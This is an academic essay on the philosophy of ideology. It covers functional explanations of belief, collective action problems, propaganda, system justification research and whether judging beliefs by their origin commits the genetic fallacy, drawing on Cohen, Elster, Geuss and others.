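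On the pure functional view, the critic needs to show only that the belief discourages the pickers from asking for more and that the gap between their pay and the director's is unjust. She doesn't need the payroll. Whether the gap is unjust depends on her theory of justice. Suppose the pickers earn £24,000 a year, but would earn £22,000 under any more equal scale because fewer people would take the jobs that keep the firm productive. A strict egalitarian may still call the present gap unjust. Rawls allows inequalities that leave the worst-off better off than they would otherwise be. He meant this principle for the basic institutions of a society, so we should imagine the same figures for the whole labour market. The egalitarian would then call the wages belief an ideology and a Rawlsian would not, even if they agreed about all the facts, including the belief's effects.

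The two views also differ when the pickers' lower pay really does reflect lower output, but their output is low because the firm has never trained them. If the pay gap is unjust and the belief helps to maintain it, the belief is an ideology on the pure functional view. Shelby's definition also requires a distortion, which a critic might find if the pickers overlook the lack of training and assume that their low output is simply how things are. If they know about the lack of training and are right about the other facts, the belief isn't an ideology on Shelby's definition, even though it may hold them back just as much.

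### True beliefs that support power

Cases like this are a reason to keep the functional mode independent of falsity. Haslanger cites the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who observed that the more pervasive inequality is, the more it is simply "there". Power changes the facts, and people can then describe them accurately, as the employer does in noticing that most carers are women. A critic who had to find an error first would have the least to say about the societies that power had shaped most thoroughly.

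A critic may not even find a single shared belief to examine. Haslanger imagines an oligarchy whose rulers hold an explicit doctrine and organize society around it, while everyone else goes along for different reasons. Some may think the rulers wise, others may be following custom, and their beliefs may have no error in common. A critic can describe such a society by studying what people do and what their actions maintain, without first deciding what is wrong with each person's opinion. McCarney adds that a belief may even serve a class better when that class holds it lightly, as in the familiar combination of sceptical rulers and pious subjects.

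McCarney thinks that Marx used the concept in this way. Marx praised the economist David Ricardo as honest and disinterested, and accused Malthus of falsifying his conclusions to please the aristocracy. Yet he treated both men's work as ideologically significant, because Ricardo's theory, whatever his motives, was on the whole in the interest of the industrial bourgeoisie. Marx also wrote in *The Communist Manifesto* that some bourgeois ideologists come to understand the whole historical movement, which would be strange if being an ideologist meant being deluded. In *The German Ideology*, Marx often writes of "ideological deception" and "ideological distortion", which seems to count against this reading, but McCarney replies that these phrases would be redundant if ideology were deceptive by definition. His reading remains controversial, and *How Are Ideologies False?* (2024) endorses the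 opposite view, that falsity is central to Marx's concept.

Even if McCarney is right about Marx, his concept of ideology isn't critical by itself. The fact that Ricardo's theory suited factory owners is no objection to the theory, and whether it is a reason not to spread the theory depends on what one thinks of factory owners' power. Morris argues that the purely functional tradition encourages scepticism, cynicism and political indifference. It could do so because people who think of every belief as a weapon may stop asking whether any belief is true.

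A critic working in the functional mode can accept that a belief is true and still use what she knows about its effects to decide what to investigate, which institutions to change, or what else people need to hear. In the warehouse that never trained its pickers, for example, she could tell them that the payroll figures are accurate and still ask them to sign the petition.

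## Whether societies produce the beliefs that keep them stable

A warehouse worker's belief that market wages reward contribution may keep her from asking for a raise. If so, the belief helps her employer, but it doesn't follow that she holds it because it helps him, just as rain doesn't fall because it helps umbrella sellers.

A critic in the functional mode does not need the further claim that beliefs exist because they sustain the social order. But the theory of ideology was also meant to explain why so many unjust societies last, and it would not explain this if the beliefs that sustain them arose only by chance. Rosen finds both claims in Adorno's phrase "necessary false consciousness". He thinks the phrase most naturally means that false beliefs sustain the social order and exist because they sustain it. Roberts finds the same two claims in the standard version of the theory, which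 he calls "Ideology 101" and considers worthless.

### Explaining something by its effects

A functional explanation explains why something exists by its effects. For example, giraffes have long necks because long necks let them eat leaves they couldn't otherwise reach. This seems backwards, since a giraffe has its neck before it eats the leaves, and a cause can't come after its effect.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen dealt with this difficulty in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), a defence of functional explanation in Marxism. On his account, what explains the neck is not the eating but something that was true beforehand, namely that longer necks would help giraffes to feed. He generalized the idea into what he called a consequence law. If E is the thing we want to explain and F is its effect, the law has this form:

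If (E would bring about F), then E comes about.

In the warehouse example, the law would be that if believing their wages are fair would keep the pickers quiet, they come to believe it. Showing only that the belief keeps them quiet establishes the "if" clause, but not the law itself.

Cohen thought we could have good evidence for such a law before we knew how it worked, just as doctors knew that aspirin relieves headaches long before they knew why. A Marxist might compare many societies and find that stabilizing beliefs reliably appear where they would be useful and seldom elsewhere. She would still lack what Cohen called an "elaborating explanation", which shows how a thing's effect helps to produce it. Biologists have one for the giraffe's long neck. Animals with slightly longer necks ate better and left more young, which inherited the longer necks. Rosen points out that we need this explanation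 because a species, unlike a single owl hunting mice, does not look after itself.

Jon Elster disputed Cohen's view in "Belief, Bias and Ideology", which is included in Eagleton's reader. He objected that we can't tell from a consequence law whether a connection is real or a coincidence. Suppose that pickers believe their pay is fair mainly in towns with one large employer. The belief does most to keep the peace there, because pickers who can't move to another firm might otherwise strike. But pickers in those towns may think their wage is fair simply because they have no other wage to compare it with. The belief would then occur exactly where it is useful, even though its usefulness did nothing to produce it.

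Cohen replied that experiments and comparisons could separate the two cases. In this example, we could look for one-employer towns where pickers know what other firms pay. Elster answered that in practice nobody could make the right comparisons without knowing something about the mechanism. We thought of checking what the pickers know about other wages only because we had already guessed how they form the belief. He doubted that any historical explanation had met Cohen's standard using consequence laws alone.

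### Beliefs that the oppressed invent themselves

Elster therefore asked for a feedback mechanism, a causal chain from a belief's effects back to the belief. He allowed that natural selection and psychological reinforcement might provide one when a belief benefits its holder. But he found it hard to imagine how an advantage to the ruling class could produce illusions in the people it rules.

Elster agreed that oppressed people often believe in the justice of the order that oppresses them. He explained this using the French historian Paul Veyne's study of the ancient world. A dependent man on a great estate could see that he owed his food and safety to his master and would be worse off without him, so he concluded that a society without masters would be intolerable. But this doesn't follow, because losing his own master while others remained is different from living in a society with no masters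 at all. Elster compared the feudal lord, who protected his serfs mainly against other lords, to a gangster who justifies his protection racket by pointing to rival gangsters.

Elster thinks a similar illusion affects beliefs about wages. Suppose that one picker working alone packs 10 crates an hour, a second adds 8, and a third adds 6. If the firm pays each of them what it would lose if she left, each gets the value of 6 crates. Each can correctly think that the firm would lose only 6 crates without her, but if all three left, it would lose 24, not 18. Each is paid as if she were the last worker hired, though only one of them can be. Whether the owner is entitled to the difference, perhaps because he provides the shelves and trolleys, is a separate question. But the pickers can overlook that question without anyone deceiving them.

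People may also ease the pain of wanting what they can't have by deciding that their lot is just. Elster adds that they tend to become meeker than their situation requires. This benefits their rulers, but Veyne argues that the rulers didn't cause it and that deliberate propaganda would have spoiled the effect, because people believe rulers are superior only if those rulers never try to prove it.

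Cohen made two objections to a draft of the essay. The first, which the philosopher Martin Hollis shared, was that the rulers are partly responsible for the mistake because they control education and could have corrected it. Elster replied that moral responsibility is not causal responsibility, that omissions are not normally causes, and that rulers often share the belief. The reply about omissions is the weakest, because we do say that a gardener's failure to water the plants killed them, and because forbidding a schoolteacher to correct the mistake is an act, not just an omission.

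Cohen's other objection was that if the oppressed had not invented a justification, the rulers would have used force. He concluded that something was bound to keep the society stable, and that we can explain its presence by its stabilizing effect. Elster left open whether this kind of explanation is sound, but he thought it too general to explain ideology. If the warehouse's managers would otherwise have kept order by threatening to fire people, Cohen's argument might explain why something keeps the pickers quiet, but not why they believe their pay is fair.

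### Hostages and a lone gunman

Rosen presents the theory of ideology with a dilemma. If a society maintains itself directly, as an owl does, the theory needs no further mechanism, but we need a reason to think that societies are like that. He would accept the assumption if it led to good explanations that we couldn't get without it, but he thinks it doesn't. If a society is more like a species, the theory needs an elaborating explanation in terms of individuals, and Marxists have nothing comparable to natural selection to offer.

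Rosen also doubts that there is a regular pattern to explain, since it isn't clear that societies generally produce the beliefs they need to survive. In his view, writers such as the French Marxist Louis Althusser take for granted that they do. Althusser asks how a society maintains its economic relations, which assumes that it does. Others argue that since capitalist societies are oppressive and their members accept them, the members must suffer from false consciousness, and that the society must have produced it. Rosen thinks neither conclusion follows.

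People may comply with a social order that they don't accept at all. Rosen compares them to hostages held by a lone gunman, who all know they could overpower him together but can't coordinate. Suppose there are twenty hostages and the gunman has six bullets. If they all rush him, each runs at most a 30 percent risk of being shot, and each thinks her freedom is worth that risk. A hostage who rushes him alone will almost certainly die. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each hostage would join if she knew that the others would, but without that knowledge she sits still.

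If each hostage would rather sit still and leave the risk to the other nineteen, whatever they do, there is also a free-rider problem. Nobody moves, though all of them would prefer a general attack to staying where they are. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. With or without this problem, doing nothing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. An observer who saw the hostages sitting quietly might think they had accepted the gunman's authority.

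Heath (2000), in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*, used this kind of reasoning against ideology critique in general. Barrett (2023), in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, reports that Heath thinks collective action problems explain most oppressive practices better than ideology does. Telling people they would all be better off under another arrangement doesn't change what each of them stands to lose by acting alone. Heath thinks there is good evidence of a collective action problem when a practice continues even though nearly everyone seems to have accepted the criticism of it.

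Kirun Sankaran went further in 2020, arguing, according to Barrett, that a practice can outlast the ideology behind it. Everyone in a community might come to see its rules about female chastity as unjust, but a family that broke them alone would still suffer for it. Foot-binding in China is one such case, since parents bound their daughters' feet partly so that the daughters could marry. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), quotes figures showing that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero by 1919. Slow persuasion alone would hardly produce such a sudden fall, which makes more sense if families had been waiting for one another to stop.

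### How defenders reply

Barrett accepts the game theory but denies that it makes ideology critique useless. Whether an arrangement is in equilibrium depends on what people want and what they think they can do, and an ideology can distort both. Suppose a minority has convinced everyone else that it is much stronger than it is. Each person then prefers to stay at home even if all the others revolt. If people learn how weak the rulers are, each may prefer to join once others do. By correcting the false belief, the critic makes a coordinated revolt possible, provided people also know that others have changed their minds.

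A critic may sometimes need to persuade only a few people. Barrett imagines women who believe they can be happy only as housewives. Some who lose this belief would take jobs at once, others only when 30 percent of women work, others at 31 percent, and so on. Persuading a few women could then lead many more to take jobs. But if nobody's threshold lay between 10 and 30 percent, the increase would stop at 10 percent. Barrett's examples show that criticizing an ideology can make a difference, but he doesn't claim that it usually does.

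Buchanan (2025), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, argues that ideology may keep people from ever facing a collective action problem. They face one only if they are considering whether to act. Someone who thinks the social order is natural, or doesn't notice that it oppresses her, or believes that people like her are powerless, won't wonder whether others would join. Buchanan uses "ideology" in a wider sense than the pejorative one, counts revolutionary doctrines as ideologies, and says that they can help people to act. A soldier who thinks he has a duty to the revolution may not ask what he might lose or whether others will fight.

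The Stockholm philosopher Tännsjö argues that what he calls the "gunman theory" explains why egoists fail to revolt, but that people who care about the common good would act. He also thinks that a well-functioning oppressive system tends to undermine the social conditions that help people to act.

Both explanations can be true of different people in the same place. *Ideology vs. Collective Action*, an article in the journal *Erkenntnis*, recommends deciding case by case. In the warehouse, 35 pickers saw the proof that pay did not follow output and still refused to sign the union's petition for higher pay. To find out why, the union could circulate a second petition and promise to keep all names secret unless 60 of the 100 pickers sign. If 20 of the 35 sign on these terms, fear of acting alone probably stopped them the first time. The other 15 may be leaving the risk to their colleagues, or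 they may think the pay is fair for some other reason. The union would have to ask them to find out which.

Barrett and Buchanan show how an ideology could keep people from acting. This supports the claim that beliefs help keep societies stable, but it doesn't explain why people hold those beliefs.

### Control of media and schooling

If the ruling class controls the production of thought, as Marx held, people may accept its ideas because they hear no others. Rosen finds this odd because Marxists usually hold that people form ideas that suit their interests. That would explain why the rulers think as they do, but Marxists suppose that the ruled take in ideas passively from outside.

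Kogelmann (2025), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, gives two reasons why control of the media can't be the whole explanation. One is competition. Suppose two rich people each own a newspaper, and one paper already supports the ruling class. If many readers would prefer a critical paper, the other owner can make money by printing one. The owners as a class might do better if neither printed a critical paper, but each has a reason to do it, just as each firm in a cartel has a reason to undercut the agreed price. This argument is strongest where anyone may publish, and has little force where the government closes critical newspapers.

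His other reason is the evidence on propaganda, which tends to work on people who already lean its way.

- In Nazi Germany, wider access to radio went with more antisemitism in places that had a history of it. In places without one, an increase in access of one standard deviation (a statistical measure of how much access typically varied) went with 28 percent fewer deportations of Jews. It also went with 45 percent fewer letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.
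- In north-eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian television increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates where sympathy for Russia was already strong. In precincts where such candidates had won less than 30 percent at the previous election, it reduced their vote.
- In the American presidential election of 2000, access to Fox News raised support for George W. Bush by 2.6 percent among Republicans and lowered it by 0.5 percent among Democrats. The researchers found a rise of 3.7 percent among independents but had little confidence in that figure.

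Kogelmann concludes that propaganda for the ruling class can win over the oppressed only if they are already inclined to believe it. But these studies are about broadcasts to adults who already had political opinions. Ten years of school may have given them that inclination, even if a few years of radio could not.

To confirm that control of schools or media produces acceptance, we would need cases where control changed for reasons unrelated to local opinion, and where people not already inclined to accept the new message came to accept it afterwards. This would show only that the message worked. To show that the belief exists because it helps those in power, we would also need evidence that those in control chose the message for that effect. For example, a firm might show its training film only in warehouses where pickers complain about pay, and replace the film whenever the complaints continue.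 This would be a feedback mechanism that works through the managers' intentions. But it would also be deliberate propaganda, and the theory of ideology was meant to explain acceptance without deliberate propaganda.

### Selective survival of ideas

Useful beliefs can take hold without anyone designing them if powerful people favour some of the ideas already in circulation. Elster's essay in Eagleton's reader allows for this, especially in the social sciences, where theories are hard to refute and need financial support. His example, from a study by Tove Stang Dahl, is a contest between French and Italian schools of criminology. He considers both scientifically worthless. The Italian school lost because it was too deterministic for the judges and prison experts whose cooperation it needed, since they could hardly justify punishing people who had no free will.

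This resembles natural selection more closely than the other mechanisms do, because it has variants and something that sorts them. To confirm it in another case, a historian would have to find the rival ideas as they stood before the sorting and show that some won support because they suited the patrons. The same idea should do badly where it doesn't suit the patrons. A researcher who looked only at the theories that survived could easily find a use for each. Even a well-documented case would mainly explain what universities teach and publishers print, and it would take something more to explain why a picker believes it.

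### Motivated reasoning

Kogelmann tries to explain why oppressed people hold a belief that keeps the system stable by looking at what they gain from it. The belief may protect their self-respect, because it is hard to accept that one is being exploited or that one's life could have gone much better. It may also bring practical benefits. A woman who believes that women ought to look feminine will find it easier to make the effort, and in a sexist society that effort may bring her friends, a partner and a better job. One more believer adds almost nothing to the system's stability, so the belief can be good for her even though everyone would be better off if nobody held it.

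People can't believe whatever suits them, but they can look for evidence in a biased way. Kogelmann mentions that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable genetic disorder, rarely take the test for it, and that those who don't take it greatly underestimate their risk. People who test positive change their plans, for instance by preparing to retire early. He acknowledges that this kind of reasoning has limits, since a slave can't avoid the evidence that her society treats people unequally. She might still persuade herself that the inequality is "natural", because it isn't clear what would count as evidence against that.

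The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have built models in which a whole society reasons like this. They start from a difference between American and European beliefs about poverty. According to figures Kogelmann quotes, 29 percent of Americans believe that the poor are trapped in poverty, compared with 60 percent of Europeans, and about 60 percent of Americans think the poor are lazy, compared with 26 percent of Europeans. Actual mobility differs much less. Between 1984 and 1999, 34 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Germans in the middle fifth of incomes moved into the top two fifths.

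In the models, people in a country with little welfare have to work hard to avoid poverty, and they motivate themselves by believing that effort is rewarded. People who hold this belief vote for little welfare. Where taxes and benefits are high, people need the belief less, fewer hold it, and they vote to keep the benefits.

This is very close to the feedback Elster asked for. Belief in effort keeps welfare low, and low welfare gives people a reason to keep believing in effort. The belief persists partly because of its effect on institutions, and no ruler has to plan this. But the same mechanism also keeps generous welfare states stable, so it gives no reason to expect that a society's beliefs will favour its rulers in particular. The survey figures fit the models but can't confirm them, because the two continents differ in so many other ways. A better test would be a country that suddenly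 cut benefits for some people but not others. If the models are right, those who lost their benefits should come to believe more strongly in effort.

### Thinking an order just and thinking it inevitable

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James C. Scott distinguished two theories of false consciousness. In the thick version, subordinate people actively believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they comply because they have come to think that the order is natural and inevitable. A peasant fits the thick version if he believes that his landlord deserves the rent, and the thin version if he thinks that the landlord is a thief but that there will always be landlords.

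Scott found the thick version untenable and the thin one more plausible, but he thought even the thin one claimed too much, because people who have never seen another social order can still imagine their own turned upside down, as they do in folk tales and carnivals. In the Malay rice-growing village where he had lived, poor villagers were usually respectful to the rich in public, but among themselves they called the rich greedy, and they deliberately worked slowly and pilfered grain. He warned that historians mostly have records of what subordinate people did in front of the powerful, which make acceptance look more common than it was.

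If a society fits only the thin version, its members are resigned to their rulers but do not think the rulers have a right to rule, so it would not be a case of domination in Geuss's sense.

### Surveys of people at the bottom

Psychologists have studied acceptance directly using system justification theory. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji, who proposed the theory in 1994, hold that people are motivated to see existing arrangements as fair, legitimate and necessary, even against their own interests. In *System Justification Theory*, Dohmen (2024) describes the theory's subject as the defence of a destructive status quo "from below".

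In its strongest form, the theory predicts that the people who do worst under a system will justify it most, because they have the most discomfort to relieve. Jost and colleagues (2003), in *Social Inequality and the Reduction of Ideological Dissonance on Behalf of the System*, tested this prediction with five US national surveys. Low-income respondents were more likely than high-income respondents to say that large pay differences are necessary to get people to make an effort. Low-income Latinos were more likely than richer ones to think the government is run for the benefit of all. Low-income respondents and African Americans were also more willing than others to limit the right of citizens and the media to criticize the government.

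The psychologist Mark Brandt repeated the test with a much larger sample in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013). He used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in all, to test whether people of lower status saw their social system as more legitimate. On average, across years in the United States and across countries, the effect was either practically zero or reversed, with people of lower status seeing the system as less legitimate. If the belief relieved the discomfort of low status, one would expect the effect to be stronger where inequality was greater, but it was not reliably so. Brandt concluded that the effect was not robust. His sample was large enough to detect even small differences, so the earlier findings probably depended on the particular questions and groups studied.

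Later work suggests that how status is measured also matters. Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Testing the Status-Legitimacy Hypothesis in China* that people's objective status and their own sense of their status predicted support for the system in opposite directions.

Brandt's result counts against the claim that disadvantaged people accept the system more than others do, but it doesn't show that they reject it. If 60 percent of the rich and 55 percent of the poor in a country call its economy fair, the claim is false there, but most of the poor still accept the economy. Kogelmann began as a sceptic about ideology, but research in social psychology persuaded him that disadvantaged people sometimes hold beliefs that seem contrary to their interests.

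The survey questions don't always separate acceptance from resignation. Someone who agrees that large pay differences are necessary may still regret them, which is closer to Scott's thin version than to the thick one. If people hide their opinions from landlords and employers, some may also hide them from interviewers, especially where criticism is dangerous.

The surveys give even less evidence of why people accept the system. A poor person might call it fair because the belief comforts her, because she learned it at school, or because she thinks the system works tolerably well. The psychologists Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears have suggested that disadvantaged people also support a system when they hope that their group can still rise within it. People with any of these reasons would give the same answer on a questionnaire. To tell the reasons apart, researchers would have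 to follow the same people over time and see whether their answers change when they lose their jobs, change schools or give up hope of promotion. Even then, they would know only what makes people accept the system. They would still need to find out whether the usefulness of that acceptance to those in power helped to produce it.

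## Criticizing beliefs for their origin, and the genetic fallacy

Suppose researchers found that a poor person believes the economy is fair because the belief comforts her. A critic working in the genetic mode would count this against the belief. The usual objection is that such a critic commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a belief is false (or true) merely from its origin. Her belief may be true even if she holds it for comfort.

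### The case against judging beliefs by their origin

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, illustrates the objection with the belief that the cat is on the mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true, whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether he saw the cat, imagined it or got the idea from a blow to the head. Similarly, a politician may support gun control only because a study found that voters would otherwise reject her, but that doesn't make gun control a bad policy. Nor does it become a good policy if her support costs her donations, though we may admire her courage.

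Philosophers named the genetic fallacy between the world wars. In 1926, the American philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* and accused it of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant substituting psychology for logic. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, whose textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934) is often credited with the term, warned against confusing the history of a science with its logical structure. For example, a historian may trace geometry to Egyptian land surveyors without showing how any theorem follows from the axioms.

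Later philosophers usually explain the fallacy with a distinction from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). As Ward (2010) recounts in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Reichenbach separated the context of discovery from the context of justification. The context of discovery is how a scientist comes upon an idea, which is a matter for psychologists and historians. The context of justification is the argument that shows how well the facts support the idea. People commit the genetic fallacy when they treat a fact about discovery as if it were part of the justification.

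The standard example is the German chemist August Kekulé, who said in 1890 that he had once dozed off, dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail, and woken with the idea that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Although dreams are a poor source of chemical knowledge, the ring explained why chemists who replaced one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with chlorine always got the same compound, and why they could get three different ones by replacing two. Some historians doubt that Kekulé had the dream, but whether he did makes no difference to the chemistry.

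Reichenbach's distinction also gives people an answer to critics who reject their ideas because of who they are. The Nazis drove him from his post in Berlin in 1933, and Ward mentions the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted to rule out any difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. The same answer applies to an ideology critic who dismisses an economic theory as bourgeois without looking at the arguments for it.

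But if origins were always irrelevant, we could never use them to support a belief either. Klement notes that some textbooks apply the term "genetic fallacy" only to attacks on a belief's source, although the reason they give would also rule out using the source to defend the belief. Yet we constantly trust beliefs because of their origin. Someone who looks at the mat in daylight from six feet away is very likely to be right about whether the cat is on it. Klement also imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will take place in Athens, without remembering how he learned it. He knows that he rarely forms such beliefs at random, so he probably read it somewhere reliable and has good reason to trust it.

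A more recent textbook chapter, *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), defines the fallacy as arguing for a conclusion based solely on origin, and says only that the origin of a claim may be irrelevant to its truth. This leaves room for the genetic mode of criticism, but a critic has to explain why a belief's particular origin should count against it.

### Origins in society, class and motive

In the chapter that Eagleton reprints, Geuss describes three ways the origin of a form of consciousness might make it ideological. He takes one from the sociologist W. G. Runciman's reading of the later Engels, in which beliefs and attitudes are ideologically false if they are causally related to the believer's social situation and thereby to his interests.

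Defining ideology by its social origin covers too much. An order picker knows that seven eights are fifty-six because she grew up in a society that teaches children arithmetic, and knowing it is in her interest, but that doesn't make it ideology. McCarney points out that Marx thought people's social existence determined their consciousness in general, so a social cause can't be what sets ideology apart. He considers it a kind of genetic fallacy to define ideology by its origin, and he denies that Marx did so. A critic could limit the definition to beliefs that people hold only because of their interests. Marx was wary of finding interests everywhere, and joked that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's nose wouldn't smell anything unless it had an interest in doing so, but he did think that interests had shaped some economists' conclusions.

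A belief shaped by someone's interests may not serve those interests, so a critic who knows where a belief came from still has to find out whom it helps. In Eagleton's reader, Elster gives the example of a man whose wish for a promotion makes him believe he is about to get one, and whose self-confidence then ruins his chances. Elster also mentions George Fitzhugh, who published a defence of Southern slavery in 1857 with arguments so blatant that they may have done his cause more harm than good.

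Geuss's next version comes from Mannheim, who held that forms of consciousness are ideological because they express the class position of the people who hold them, with its typical experiences, interests and values. Geuss replies that such an outlook may simply not suit other people. Small farmers, for example, may think it shameful to borrow money, which is sensible if one bad harvest could cost them their land. A clerk with a steady salary who could safely take out a mortgage doesn't need this attitude. But the farmers aren't deluded, and the clerk can see without knowing anything about farming that the attitude doesn't suit him. That is his reason for rejecting it, although the attitude's history explains why it doesn't suit him.

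Some critics go further and reject beliefs because of the social position of the people who hold them. Ward attributes to the feminist theorist Jane Flax the claim that we should reject a belief as distorted if it originates with a man embedded in a patriarchal society. Klement replies that such arguments are invalid unless one can show that people in that position are very likely to be wrong. Whether they are depends on the subject. A landlord's position may well mislead him about how tenants live, but there is no reason to think it would mislead him about the boiling point of water.

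The Frankfurt School modelled its version of this criticism on psychoanalysis, and Geuss finds that version the most promising. In psychoanalysis, a rationalization is a respectable reason that someone gives for an action or belief that comes from another motive, which he hides from himself. Ideologies might be collective rationalizations, systems of belief that people accept for reasons they could not acknowledge.

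Geuss asks of all three why anything about a belief's history should give us grounds to reject it. He grants that an unsavoury history may make us very suspicious of a belief, so that we examine it more carefully than usual and think twice before adopting the attitudes that go with it. But suspicion is a reason to look for faults, and we may not find any.

### Motives that people could not acknowledge

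Geuss accepts that the genetic fallacy is a fallacy for scientific statements. Saving the genetic mode, he thinks, requires showing that the same reasoning isn't always fallacious for forms of consciousness, which include attitudes and habits as well as beliefs. He begins with a case where the reasoning fails. Someone has cultivated a habit of virtuous action for narcissistic reasons that he doesn't admit to himself and would find unacceptable. He might, for instance, visit the sick every Sunday because he likes to think about how good he is. If he discovers this, he may stop going or carry on with less enthusiasm. Either way, he can still see that visiting them was the right thing to do.

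Ideologies are supposed to be different because people not only don't acknowledge their motives for accepting them but couldn't. Geuss takes this to mean that if people had to recognize the motive, they would lose much of their drive to keep the ideology and would also see that they had no reason to accept it. Imagine a golf club that requires every applicant to have the support of two families who have belonged for twenty years. The members say that this preserves the club's traditions, but they have happily given up every other tradition, and they waive the requirement for newcomers who aren't Jewish. Their real motive is to keep Jews out, though each of them thinks of himself as free of prejudice. If they admitted this motive to themselves, they could no longer justify the rule.

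We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. People hold a form of consciousness only because of a certain motive.
2. They don't know that this is their motive.
3. If they acknowledged it, they would see that they have no reason to hold the form of consciousness.
4. They therefore keep it only because they are ignorant of their motive or mistaken about it.

The form of consciousness counts as a delusion because it depends on this ignorance. Geuss answered the question about harmful functions in much the same way, but there the ignorance was about the effects of a form of consciousness.

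The third step of the argument fails for the man who visits the sick, since he still has a good reason to go. It also fails for a picker who believes, because the idea comforts her, that pay follows output, if she has also seen payroll figures that support the belief. She can admit that she wanted it to be true and still point to the figures. For a factual belief, the third step holds only if the person has no good evidence, and then a critic could object to the lack of evidence without mentioning motives. The argument works best for rules, customs and attitudes like those of the golf club, where assessing them mostly means assessing the reasons people give.

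One of the three doubts Geuss leaves open is whether people ever adopt a form of consciousness solely from a motive they cannot acknowledge. People usually have several motives, and some of the club's members may also enjoy the company of families they have known for years. They would then have a reason to keep the rule even after admitting the other motive, though perhaps not a good enough one.

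He also thinks the argument should explain more fully what it means to say that a motive "cannot" be acknowledged. The members might be psychologically unable to admit it, whatever anyone shows them, or they might be able to admit it, but not while keeping both the rule and their good opinion of themselves. The argument needs something like the second reading, on which the result varies from person to person. For example, a member who admits that he wants to keep Jews out, and doesn't mind this about himself, is a bigot but isn't deluded about his motives.

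Finally, Geuss doubts whether the argument applies to other kinds of origin. Many people hold beliefs that they picked up as children and never thought about again, and they may have no hidden motive for holding them. If something is wrong with such an origin, the critic needs a different account of what it is.

### False, unjustified, or held for other reasons

Critics have drawn at least three conclusions from the origin of a belief: that the belief is false, that it is unjustified, and that the person doesn't hold it for the reasons she gives. Each conclusion requires different evidence.

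A belief's origin alone seldom shows that it is false. Klement mentions the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Nobody should trust it, but it is right about half the time, so we can't conclude that its answers are false. We could draw that conclusion only about a process that produces more false beliefs than true ones, which Klement calls "anti-reliable". His examples are mirrors that make a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it, and teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. He hopes that such processes are rare, and concludes that it is much easier to support a belief by its origin than to refute one.

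Ward uses himself as an example. Andy claims that someone is closely monitoring everything he does, and he claims this mainly because he has paranoid schizophrenia. It doesn't follow that the claim is false. We could make the argument valid by adding that every claim with this cause is false, but we have no reason to believe that. Ward doesn't think the illness makes the claim improbable either, since people who know about it and care about him may well be keeping an eye on him. The argument would be stronger if we also knew that he had no close friends, nobody took much interest in his welfare, and he had only recently fallen ill.

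It is easier to show from a belief's origin that it is unjustified than that it is false. Ward cites *The Future of an Illusion*, in which Freud argues that people believe all good is finally rewarded and all evil punished because they need to make their helplessness tolerable. Freud concluded that this belief is unjustified. He called it an illusion but allowed that an illusion can be true. His conclusion follows only if believers have nothing else to support the belief, and if a need for comfort would have produced it whether or not it was true. Philosophers disagree about which origins take away a belief's justification, but they generally accept that independent evidence can restore it.

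Maarten Boudry makes this last point in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA. He writes that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that the tobacco industry later used this to argue against smoking bans elsewhere. The argument fails because we have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, whoever discovered it. Similarly, someone who has a proof that there is no largest prime number needn't worry that he was drunk when he first came to believe it. But Boudry thinks we seldom have evidence that good, and that without it, knowing where a belief came from often helps us judge how credible it is. He therefore objects to the idea of a genetic fallacy, though he grants that an argument from origin is never deductively valid.

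The origin of a belief matters most directly when someone treats the fact that people hold it as evidence that it is true. A defender of the present pay scale might argue that because so many pickers think it fair, there must be some truth in the belief. She is assuming that they think so because the pay scale is fair. A critic can reply that they would think so even if it were unfair, because the belief is comforting or because everyone around them holds it. Klement considers this kind of reply legitimate. If the critic has the better explanation, the defender's argument fails, although the pay scale may still be fair and someone else may have a better argument that it is.

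Elster's essay in Eagleton's reader supports the third conclusion, that people may not hold a belief for the reasons they give. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan had claimed that when adequate reasons can explain a belief, there is little point in looking for social causes. Elster's counterexample is Malthus's belief in unproductive consumption, which Keynes attributed to good economic reasons and Marx to class interest. The existence of adequate reasons doesn't show that Keynes was right, since Malthus may have had those reasons but held the belief because he wanted to. Marx could support his explanation with the pattern he saw in Malthus's work, that its conclusions always suited the aristocracy.

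Elster thinks people often hold well-supported beliefs only because they want them to be true. A man who wants a promotion may have excellent grounds for expecting one and still expect it only because he wants it. Many people have good reason to be satisfied with themselves, but we sense that they would be just as satisfied without it. In such cases, a strong tendency to distort the evidence produces no distortion, because the evidence happens to support what the person wishes to believe. To detect wishful thinking, we therefore have to find out how the person formed the belief, since comparing it with the evidence won't reveal this. For this reason, Elster concludes that epistemology needs history.

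This kind of discovery is about the believer and does not discredit the belief. If Marx was right about Malthus, economists can still assess Malthus's arguments and may find them sound. But they shouldn't treat his confidence as a further reason to accept those arguments, and they should check whether he left out opposing evidence. They also shouldn't assume he would have changed his mind if the evidence had changed.

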